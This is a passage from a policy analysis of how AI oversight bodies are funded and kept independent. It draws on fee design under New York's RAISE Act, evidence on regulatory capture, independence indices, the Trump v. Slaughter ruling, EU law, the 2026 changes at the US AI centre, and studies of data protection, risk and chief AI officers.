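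This design carries two other risks. DWT warns that the Act could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. If a court suspended the Act, the fees would presumably stop too. The second risk resembles what happened at the CFPB. Charging each developer a share of the office's expenses guarantees that developers cover the budget, but not that the budget is large enough. A governor who wanted a weak office could leave posts empty, and the developers' bills would shrink.

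### Splitting a $10 million bill

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year, about what the US AI centre receives, and eight developers share the cost. If they pay equally, each owes $1.25 million. If they pay by revenue, each firm's share of the cost equals its share of the group's total revenue. The revenues in this table are invented, and bills are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Revenue ($ billion) | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | By revenue, if G and H leave | By revenue, if A and B leave |
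|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.25 | 4.17 | 4.24 | – |
| B | 60 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.54 | – |
| C | 40 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.69 | 5.00 |
| D | 20 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| E | 10 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| F | 6 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| G | 3 | 1.25 | 0.13 | – | 0.38 |
| H | 1 | 1.25 | 0.04 | – | 0.13 |

Equal shares are simple, but they take a larger percentage of revenue from small firms. A developer that just reaches $500 million in revenue would pay 0.25% of it, while developer A would pay 0.00125%. If any two firms leave, the other six would each pay $1.67 million, a third more than before.

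Under the revenue rule, the remaining firms' bills rise by less than 2% if the two smallest firms leave, but triple if the two largest, A and B, leave. The smallest firms are the most likely to leave, because a bad year can take them below the revenue threshold. A and B could leave only by keeping their models out of New York, which would cost them far more than the fee.

In all these cases the office still gets its $10 million, because the law divides that cost among the firms that remain. With a flat fee of $1.25 million per firm, the office would lose $2.5 million when two firms left, and would have to cut staff even if the other six were giving it more work than before.

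A developer would have little financial reason to refuse to register. The daily fine alone adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than the developer would owe if the cost were split equally, but the state can also recover the unpaid fee, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the failure to file.

### Whether paying for a regulator means controlling it

A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it is supposed to regulate. The argument that fees lead to capture has four steps:

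1. The regulated firms provide the regulator's money.
2. They can reduce that money, or credibly threaten to, if they dislike its decisions.
3. The regulator's leaders know this and want to protect their budget.
4. The leaders therefore treat the firms, and above all the biggest payers, more gently than they should.

A regulator funded by fees may be too lenient if the firms it supervises can reduce its income. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its type of licence. Senate investigators found in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's income, and that the agency had been far too lenient with it. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency in the same 2010 law that created the CFPB.

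FINRA, the body that regulates US stockbrokers, is the usual example in the AI debate. *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (Constellation Research, 2026) describes it as a private non-profit that is funded by members' fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren says FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it, and that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are too low.

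The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring investors' claims, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but it worked from public records.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the fees, because brokers also fill 10 of the 22 seats on FINRA's board and help write its rules. Leniency could come from the board or from staff who hope to work in the industry later, and it might be just as bad if taxpayers funded FINRA. A better test would compare how a fee-funded regulator treats its biggest and smallest payers for similar offences.

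When a fee is set by law, the second step of the argument fails, or is at least much weaker. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers do not choose their regulator and cannot legally withhold payment when they lose a case. A firm's bill depends on the office's costs and the fee formula, not on DIGIT's view of the firm's safety plans.

Firms could still lobby for a lower fee. According to the Act's sponsors, technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. However, they could also press legislators to cut an appropriation, so this is a weak reason to prefer appropriations to fees. The office's power to make rules poses a subtler danger. If DIGIT can change how it divides the charge among firms, each firm has a reason to seek its favour. A formula written into the statute would be safer.

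Reliance on one large payer is harder to fix. In the invented example, developer A pays 42% of the office's budget, about three times Washington Mutual's share. Even if A can't lawfully refuse to pay, it could dispute the bill in court, and the office might be short of $4.17 million until the case ended. A reserve worth a year's spending would make such a dispute much less of a threat to the office. Charging every developer the same amount would also cut A's share to 12.5%, but the smallest firms would pay more.

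*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes another remedy, in which Congress would create a self-regulatory body for AI and fund it by charging companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. A government supervisor would approve the body's budget, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge as a percentage of spending on computing. At 0.01%, for example, $100 billion of spending would raise $10 million. The maximum addresses a risk not covered by the capture argument, that a body with the power to bill an industry may grow without limit.

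Thomas expects this to dilute the influence of any single developer. It would for developers that rent their computing power, but Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power, so it would pay a lot under either system.

### The standards body that the labs are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to start a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported this, citing people familiar with the plan. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The labs have not said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

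They have not publicly settled who would pay for it either, though the founders are the most likely to. Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July and said it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire technical talent and buy computing power. Both plans are modeled on FINRA.

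The plan no longer includes federal oversight, an important part of what Hassabis described. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says most of the board in his version would have been independent. The three labs also wanted a government role at first, but went ahead without one after a draft White House order stalled. Stan attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Both explanations may be true.

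The body's cost depends on whether it tests models itself, which the planners are still debating. A small staff can write standards, but testing takes engineers, and Thomas puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year each. Fifty engineers would cost $50 million a year, or $16.7 million for each of the three founders. If one founder left after a bad test result, the other two would have to pay $25 million each or dismiss some of the engineers.

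All four steps of the capture argument could therefore hold for this body. A founder of a voluntary body that dislikes a decision can resign and stop funding it, whereas a developer in New York would still owe its fee. The founder may never need to threaten to leave, because the body's staff will know who funds it. Supporters could reply that leaving would be embarrassing, especially soon after a failed test, and Hassabis told Axios, as reported by TechCentral, that labs would see being tested as a mark of prestige. That might keep members from leaving, but perhaps only while the tests are easy to pass.

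The founders could reduce the problem without waiting for Congress by paying several years' money in advance into a fund that independent trustees control, and by signing contracts that make them liable for their share even if they leave. Only a law, however, could make a developer that never joined help to pay. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn's readers in response to Hassabis's original proposal that a voluntary system needs a clear, precise plan for becoming mandatory.

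## Independence from government and industry

Funding is only one way to put pressure on an oversight body. A minister can dismiss its head, refuse to renew a member's term or overturn a decision, and a firm can offer the body's staff better-paid jobs. A body is formally independent if the law protects it from such pressure, and independent in practice if it does not give in to it.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define actual independence strictly. An agency lacks it if politicians offer it inducements or threaten it, or if it takes their preferences into account without being asked. A regulator that drops a case because it guesses the minister would disapprove has lost some independence, even if the minister never contacted it.

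Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, found that legal independence did not always match independence in practice among 16 European regulators. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but much less independence from politicians in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. Because the two Swedish regulators show opposite patterns, national political habits can't be the whole explanation.

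An agency can also be more or less independent than its statute suggests. In Commonwealth countries, laws often give ministers broad powers that drafters expect them to use only in unusual situations, so an agency may be more independent than it looks. Elsewhere, politicians may be used to ignoring rules they find inconvenient.

### How political scientists measure independence

Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, built the best-known index of formal independence, which scores an agency from 0 to 1 using its legal texts. The index covers the terms of the agency's head and board, its relationship with elected politicians, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. An agency scores higher if, for example, its head has a long fixed term, politicians cannot dismiss the head over policy, and fees rather than government grants fund it.

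Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, proposed that governments may give up control because they want investors to believe their promises or because they fear that the next government will reverse their policies. His later data support both explanations. Energy, telecoms and finance regulators had more formal independence than those for food safety and the environment. AI safety regulators do work closer to that of the second group, which suggests they may also get less independence.

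Someone has to decide how much each item in the index counts. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, instead used data on 175 agencies to estimate how well each item separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. The most informative item was whether an agency's head may hold another public office, with a weight of 1.52. The source of the agency's funding had a weight of only 0.13. These weights describe patterns in legal texts, so they don't show that funding is unimportant in practice.

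Actual independence is much harder to measure. Martino Maggetti collected evidence on how often people move between an agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with either, who influences its budget and organisation, and how partisan its appointments are. He scored independence from politicians and from regulated firms separately. The method takes so much work per agency that the sample stays small.

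Hanretty and Koop used two cruder measures that they could apply to 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries:

- Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that a new agency head follows within six months.
- Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that heads stay.

Suppose an agency has had four heads in 20 years. Their average tenure is five years, so turnover is 0.2. If one of the country's five changes of government led to a new head within six months, vulnerability is also 0.2. Hanretty and Koop put the two measures on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher score meant more independence.

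The obvious weakness is that an obedient head may also stay a long time. Hanretty and Koop looked for such cases and found that only 26 of 321 heads had served 12 years or more. Eighteen of those ran agencies that had never changed heads soon after a change of government, and Hanretty and Koop found no sign of obedience in the careers of the other eight. This makes the problem less worrying in their sample but doesn't remove it.

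### How far legal protection helps

Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Across the 16 regulators, it explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians, and the relationship was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a modest real effect.

Hanretty and Koop's larger sample also shows almost no simple relationship between formal and actual independence, with a correlation of 0.03. A link appears once they control for the strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players (parties or institutions that must agree to a change). Their study and Gilardi's suggest that the link was hidden because governments with few veto players tend to give agencies more formal independence, while agencies in those countries have less actual independence. Governments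 that face the fewest constraints may therefore write the strongest protections and also find them easiest to get around.

An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that to make its financial markets regulator as independent as BaFin, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-highest level of formal independence in their sample.

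Their result is also somewhat fragile. When they counted new agency heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence fell just short of significance, even by a lenient test. Legal protection probably helps a little. Legislators still have good reason to provide it, because they can amend an agency's statute in one session but cannot strengthen the rule of law that quickly.

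Neither study shows that independence improves regulation. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent formally and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but failed to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008.

### Dismissing board members in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, American boards relied on "for-cause" protection, which lets the president dismiss a member only for reasons listed in the law. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

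President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a reason the law allowed. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the FTC's work mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", not an exercise of the president's executive power. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

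The Court later narrowed the 1935 decision without overruling it. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as at least partly executive, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the exception to new kinds of agency.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC members' protection from removal without cause is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution". The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

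Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases in-house, and sue in federal court are all executive, and that the Constitution gives executive power to the president. He also argued that protecting an agency from the president tends to make it more dependent on Congress, and that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly.

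Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed in her dissent that the Constitution has no rule on dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" over the officials whose status the majority had left unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Federal Reserve may be an exception because it resembles early national banks that presidents did not fully control. A Federal Reserve governor kept her job in a separate case decided the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' for-cause protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. An AI board could not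 use the exception under either reading because it has no comparable history.

### What this means for a federal AI board

The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to extend to dozens of similar agencies. Whether it would apply to a new AI board would depend on the board's powers.

| Power of the AI board | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
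|---|---|
| Makes binding rules for developers | Almost certainly not |
| Decides cases and imposes fines | Almost certainly not |
| Sues developers for the government | Almost certainly not |
| Tests models with developers' consent and publishes the results | Unclear |
| Only gives advice or informs Congress | Possibly |

The last two rows rest on a distinction the Court left open. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress legislate. Congress can therefore give a board strong powers or perhaps strong protection from the president, but not both.

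Fixed terms would still be lawful. They would set the latest date a member leaves and keep appointments staggered, but the president could dismiss the member at any time before that date. The president would have to do so openly, which does some political harm.

If Congress wrote for-cause protection into an AI law anyway, the courts would probably strike down only that clause, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. The president would then control a powerful board that Congress had meant to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress might find it hard to take such powers back, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

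The Congressional Research Service suggests other tools, including quorum rules and a requirement that more than a simple majority approve each action. Suppose a seven-member AI board needs five votes to act, and four members come from the president's party. Those four cannot pass a rule alone, but if the president dismisses the other three, the board cannot act at all. These tools therefore make it harder for a president to misuse the board but easier to stop it from working, as the loss of quorum at two federal boards in 2025 showed.

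The FTC, formerly an independent agency, is now close to the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's AI task force and in that role reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On Hanretty and Koop's index, a rule that lets an agency's head hold a second public post is among the clearest signs of weak formal independence.

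*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers alone. State constitutions and state laws decide whether a governor may dismiss the members of a state AI board.

### "Complete independence" in European law

The EU's highest court reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Commission v Germany* (2010). EU law required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", but in Germany the state governments supervised the authorities that checked private firms. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the firms, and that government supervision made them democratically accountable.

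The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It ruled that the authorities must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, and that the risk of political influence alone was enough to breach the law, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to suit the government. Hanretty and Koop's definition includes the same danger. The judges also noted that a government may favour firms that matter to the local economy.

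The Court found that parliament could hold an authority accountable by appointing its leaders, defining its powers and requiring it to report, while judges reviewed its decisions. The American majority saw no real accountability unless the president could dismiss the regulator's leaders. They disagreed partly because the two legal texts differ, but also because they had different views of who can hold a regulator to account.

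In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had breached the independence of its data protection authority by replacing the commissioner before the end of his six-year term as part of a reorganisation. A government therefore can't avoid the independence requirement by abolishing the office and creating a similar one.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", to safeguard their objectivity. The GDPR's rules for data protection authorities are stricter and much more specific.

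| | Data protection authorities (GDPR) | AI authorities (AI Act, Article 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Complete independence" | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Instructions from others | Explicitly forbidden | No explicit ban |
| Length of term | Normally at least four years | No rule |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer qualifies | No rule |
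| Budget | Separate and public | "Adequate" resources |

### Whether a minister can be the authority

Hungary's 2025 decree gave market surveillance to its enterprise minister, who belongs to the government and so cannot be independent of it. The legal question is whether Article 70 requires independence from the government.

The wording suggests that "independently" may not mean independent of government. It closely follows the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers products such as toys and machines. Ministries have long done this surveillance. There, "independently" mainly means that officials judge a product on the evidence and keep their distance from its maker. If EU legislators had wanted the GDPR's stricter rule for every AI authority, they could have copied it.

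However, in 2010 the Court of Justice said that a public body's independence normally means freedom from instructions and pressure, and it treated the word "complete" as reinforcing that meaning. A court could reasonably apply the ordinary meaning to Article 70 too, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question yet.

Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority for most high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and the courts must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, so a minister cannot qualify. For other AI systems, a minister could probably satisfy Article 70 if career officials decided individual cases and the minister had no power to instruct them. This is harder to believe of an enterprise minister, who is also supposed to help the firms under investigation grow.

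The same agency can also be more independent in some tasks than in others. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that German law let the government decide matters that EU energy law reserved for the Federal Network Agency, Germany's planned AI authority. That ruling would not automatically protect the agency's AI work, because it rested on stricter rules written for energy regulators.

The AI Office has no separate legal independence either. The European Commission must be independent of national governments, but no similar rule protects the office from the Commission's own leaders. The commissioner responsible for the office must also strengthen Europe's technology industry.

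### The US AI centre in 2026

The US AI centre, CAISSI, lost two directors within about four months in 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was running it as well.

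In Hanretty and Koop's sample, heads stayed for about five years on average. A few months of rapid turnover can't establish a long-term rate, and the centre was never a legally independent regulator. Still, a director whose predecessor was fired within days has an obvious reason to be careful.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The official reason is not known, and lack of staff, commercial secrecy, national security and political pressure are all possible explanations. Outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with what the administration or a developer claims, which was their best way to check its independence.

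Control then moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

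The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but The Information had relied on serving officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Because the two sets of sources have different loyalties, it is fairly likely that the reporting line has changed, although the details may differ.

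Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings may be softened to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

This worry partly conflicts with Gilardi and Maggetti's claim that an agency controlled by politicians tends to be free of industry influence because it cannot serve both. Their claim holds only if politicians and firms want different things. If the White House wants American AI companies to grow quickly, political control may give those companies more influence over the centre.

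Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This argument is serious because the centre can't force a developer to do anything, so its warning about a dangerous model matters only if somebody powerful acts on it.

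The two positions are compatible if the centre advises the White House and also publishes its results. Outsiders are worst off when the reporting line is informal and nothing is published, because they cannot see what the staff recommended or whether anybody changed it. The centre may need to keep dangerous details secret, but it could still publish the date of each evaluation, the model tested and a short conclusion.

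The administration can rearrange the centre like this because the centre exists by executive decision. The House bill of June 2026 would establish it in statute, but Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. A statute wouldn't automatically protect the director from dismissal, although a centre that only tests models and informs Congress has a stronger constitutional claim to that protection than a regulator does. Congress could also place such a body in the legislative branch, like its audit office, GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss.

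### Conflicts of interest among experts

An expert has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence, or appear to influence, official advice. Such conflicts are common in advanced AI because few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them learned at an AI company, own shares in one or hope to work for one. Academics may rely on companies for research grants, free computing power or early access to models. A panel that excluded everyone with such links might have no members who have tested a leading model.

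The AI Act requires experts on the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

The ban clearly excludes a developer's employees, but other cases are less clear. The Act's definition of a provider can include a public body that releases an AI model free of charge, so a professor at a university that releases one may be ineligible even without any link to a company. The case for excluding a former employee who kept shares in a developer is stronger. Someone who left the same firm five years ago and sold the shares may have the expertise the panel needs.

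Asking conflicted members to step aside from a case would make it harder for the panel to issue an alert if those members still counted towards the voting total. If 20 of the 60 members stepped aside because of links to a model's developer, an alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 40, or almost 78%. If 30 stepped aside, an alert would be impossible. A developer with many research partnerships could therefore become harder to warn about without trying to influence anyone. Counting only the members who may vote would solve this, perhaps with a minimum number of votes so that a handful of members could not act for the whole panel.

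US law openly allows more conflicts of interest. The official who appoints a federal advisory committee member may waive the criminal conflict-of-interest rule if the need for that person's expertise outweighs the possible conflict. Members who represent an industry or another group generally fall outside the rule, because they are expected to speak for that group. These provisions make recruitment easier, but readers of the committee's advice need to know which members were representatives.

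The panel's members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Short terms and terms that can be renewed more than once score lowest in Gilardi's index, because a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. In Portugal, for example, the government chose not to reappoint Abel Mateus as head of the competition authority after he had argued with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities.

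Short terms have one advantage in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly and an expert's links to industry can change within months. Because those links can change, a declaration of interests made on appointment soon becomes unreliable. To be useful, it should give the dates and rough value of grants, shares and computing credits, and members should update it before they vote on a named developer.

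## Safety officers in firms and public agencies

A safety officer works for the organisation she checks, so she can never be as independent as a regulator. Five features of the post decide how much she can do anyway:

- The organisation has to name one person, so that staff and regulators know whom to ask.
- That person must have expertise in the risks she reviews.
- She has direct access to the top (the chief executive or the board) without going through the managers she reviews.
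- The organisation may not dismiss or punish her for doing the job.
- She has enough time for the work and a budget of her own.

At an AI developer, the manager who wants to release a model decides how much testing it gets and is responsible for the result. The safety officer tells that manager what the tests have missed, and tells the chief executive or the board if the manager goes ahead anyway. The officer can read the firm's plans while colleagues are still writing them, before an outside inspector usually arrives, but unlike the inspector, she normally can't order changes.

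### Data protection officers in Europe

The data protection officer is the best-documented comparable post. Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR require every public body, except courts acting in their judicial role, to appoint one. Firms must appoint one if their core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records. By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered an officer.

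On paper, these officers have the first four features and part of the fifth. Their employer must publish their contact details, choose someone with "expert knowledge" and let them report directly to the highest level of management. It may not tell them how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. It must provide the resources they need, but need not give them control of a budget. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

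The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports what 25 data protection authorities found in 2023 when they examined how the post of data protection officer works in practice. The authorities sent a questionnaire to 42,875 organisations and 19,087 officers, and 17,490 (28%) completed it. Organisations supplied 86% of the replies, so most of the evidence about the officers' independence comes from their employers, who were more positive than the officers who replied.

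| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is always involved in data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Most authorities surveyed only organisations or only officers, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. The averages also give each authority equal weight, although one processed 10 replies and another 10,257.

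Many officers were short of time, and in the median country only 46% worked full-time in the post. Resources were a bigger problem in government than in business. In the surveys by four authorities that covered only private firms, on average 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in the surveys by six authorities that concentrated on the public sector. Officers in this second group were also about half as likely to have a budget.

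Some officers had a second role that could conflict with the first. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents placed the officer in top management, where she may have to check her own decisions. In February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the X-FAB Dresden case that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. In the median country, a third of respondents also had the officer draft or carry out the organisation's privacy impact assessments. Under the law, the organisation is responsible for these assessments and must ask the officer for advice.

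Officers often had little access to top management. On average, 17% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to top management at all, and another 45% said the officer was expected to report only once or twice a year. One authority found an organisation chart that connected the officer to top management with a dotted line.

At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or punished. But employers gave most of the answers, and officers who never object give no one a reason to punish them. More respondents, a median share of 14%, reported that officers received instructions on how to do their job, which the law forbids.

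Ten authorities found the overall results positive or satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. Both views are defensible, because the GDPR has led organisations to appoint a very large number of officers, and most organisations at least consult them, but it has done much less to secure full-time officers or regular meetings with the people in charge.

No later survey of this size appears to exist, but enforcement has continued. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* reports that Norway's data protection authority imposed a NOK 4 million fine in a case about an officer's conflict of interest, and that its reasoning closely followed the X-FAB ruling.

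### Chief risk officers in banks

The European survey describes the officers' working conditions but does not measure whether they prevent harm. Banks offer some evidence of whether they do, because researchers can measure banks' losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

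One yearly index of risk management at banks combines six facts about each bank. Four concern the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the bank: whether the bank has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared this index with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). This fall averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next, after allowing for differences such as size.

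Having a chief risk officer can't explain why some banks did better than others in the financial crisis, because all of the banks had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. The officers still differed in standing. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives.

The link between high scores and low risk may not be causal. A bank's caution may lead it both to take fewer risks and to pay its risk officer well. The banks' behaviour after the 1998 Russian financial crisis somewhat supports this explanation. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management than other banks for the next decade, and they did not improve it any faster.

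Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that stays constant. This method does not remove the effect of a change in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the officer would then seem to have caused the cut. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not account for the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. The bias could also run in the other direction, because a bank that plans to take large risks may first hire a strong risk officer, who would then look less effective than she is.

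The study therefore gives moderate support for appointing risk officers with rank and good pay, but no support for creating the title alone. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy their supervisors, while traders and executives keep the power. Their results are evidence that this isn't true of all banks, but it may well be true of some.

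### Chief AI officers in US agencies

The US government has tried to put an AI officer in every federal agency, after a poor record with earlier AI mandates. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went line by line through two executive orders and a 2020 law and identified 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They confirmed that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements and missed 16%. They could not establish what had happened to the other 58%. (Their text counts 11 completed requirements, but the percentages fit 12.)

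Agencies may have met some of the unverified requirements without telling the public. The evidence is firmer where agencies had to publish something. Only 5 of 41 agencies had posted a plan for regulating AI, and the Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan. Of 220 agencies that probably had to publish a list of their AI uses, 168 had not done so.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counts 150 separate requirements in the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out the details in a memorandum in March 2024. Each agency had 60 days to name a senior official with significant AI expertise, who could do the role alongside an existing job. Each of the 24 major agencies also had to convene an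 AI governance board of senior officials, to meet at least twice a year.

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named an officer as of 20 October 2024. These included all 24 major agencies and nine of the 11 other large ones. The gaps were therefore mostly in small agencies and in units inside larger departments, and it was not entirely clear that every unit needed its own officer. Daniel Ho worked on both this study and the earlier one.

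Of the 80 officers, 71 held another job, most often as chief information officer. Some told the researchers that this was practical, because deadlines were tight and a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers in larger agencies were more doubtful, since questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press already took up much of their time. Only the Justice Department had recruited from outside government, choosing a professor of computer science. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed thought the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI.

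Funding was also limited. About 65% of agencies did not specifically request funds for AI in their budget proposals for 2025. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's operations, perhaps enough for one or two senior staff. Wang and colleagues treat the Defense Department as an outlier because it requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

Of 42 agencies that published plans for complying with the memorandum, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, including all 24 that had to have one. Only 14 explained how the body would achieve its aims. The plans describe what agencies intended to do, so they do not show whether the bodies met or rejected anything.

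Government auditors have been more positive than the Stanford researchers, but they looked at different duties. According to Wang and colleagues, GAO found in 2023 that agencies had left important AI requirements unfinished. GAO later examined 13 AI management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and judged all of them "fully implemented". Agencies did not have to name their chief AI officers until May 2024, so the later review does not show how well the officers do their jobs.

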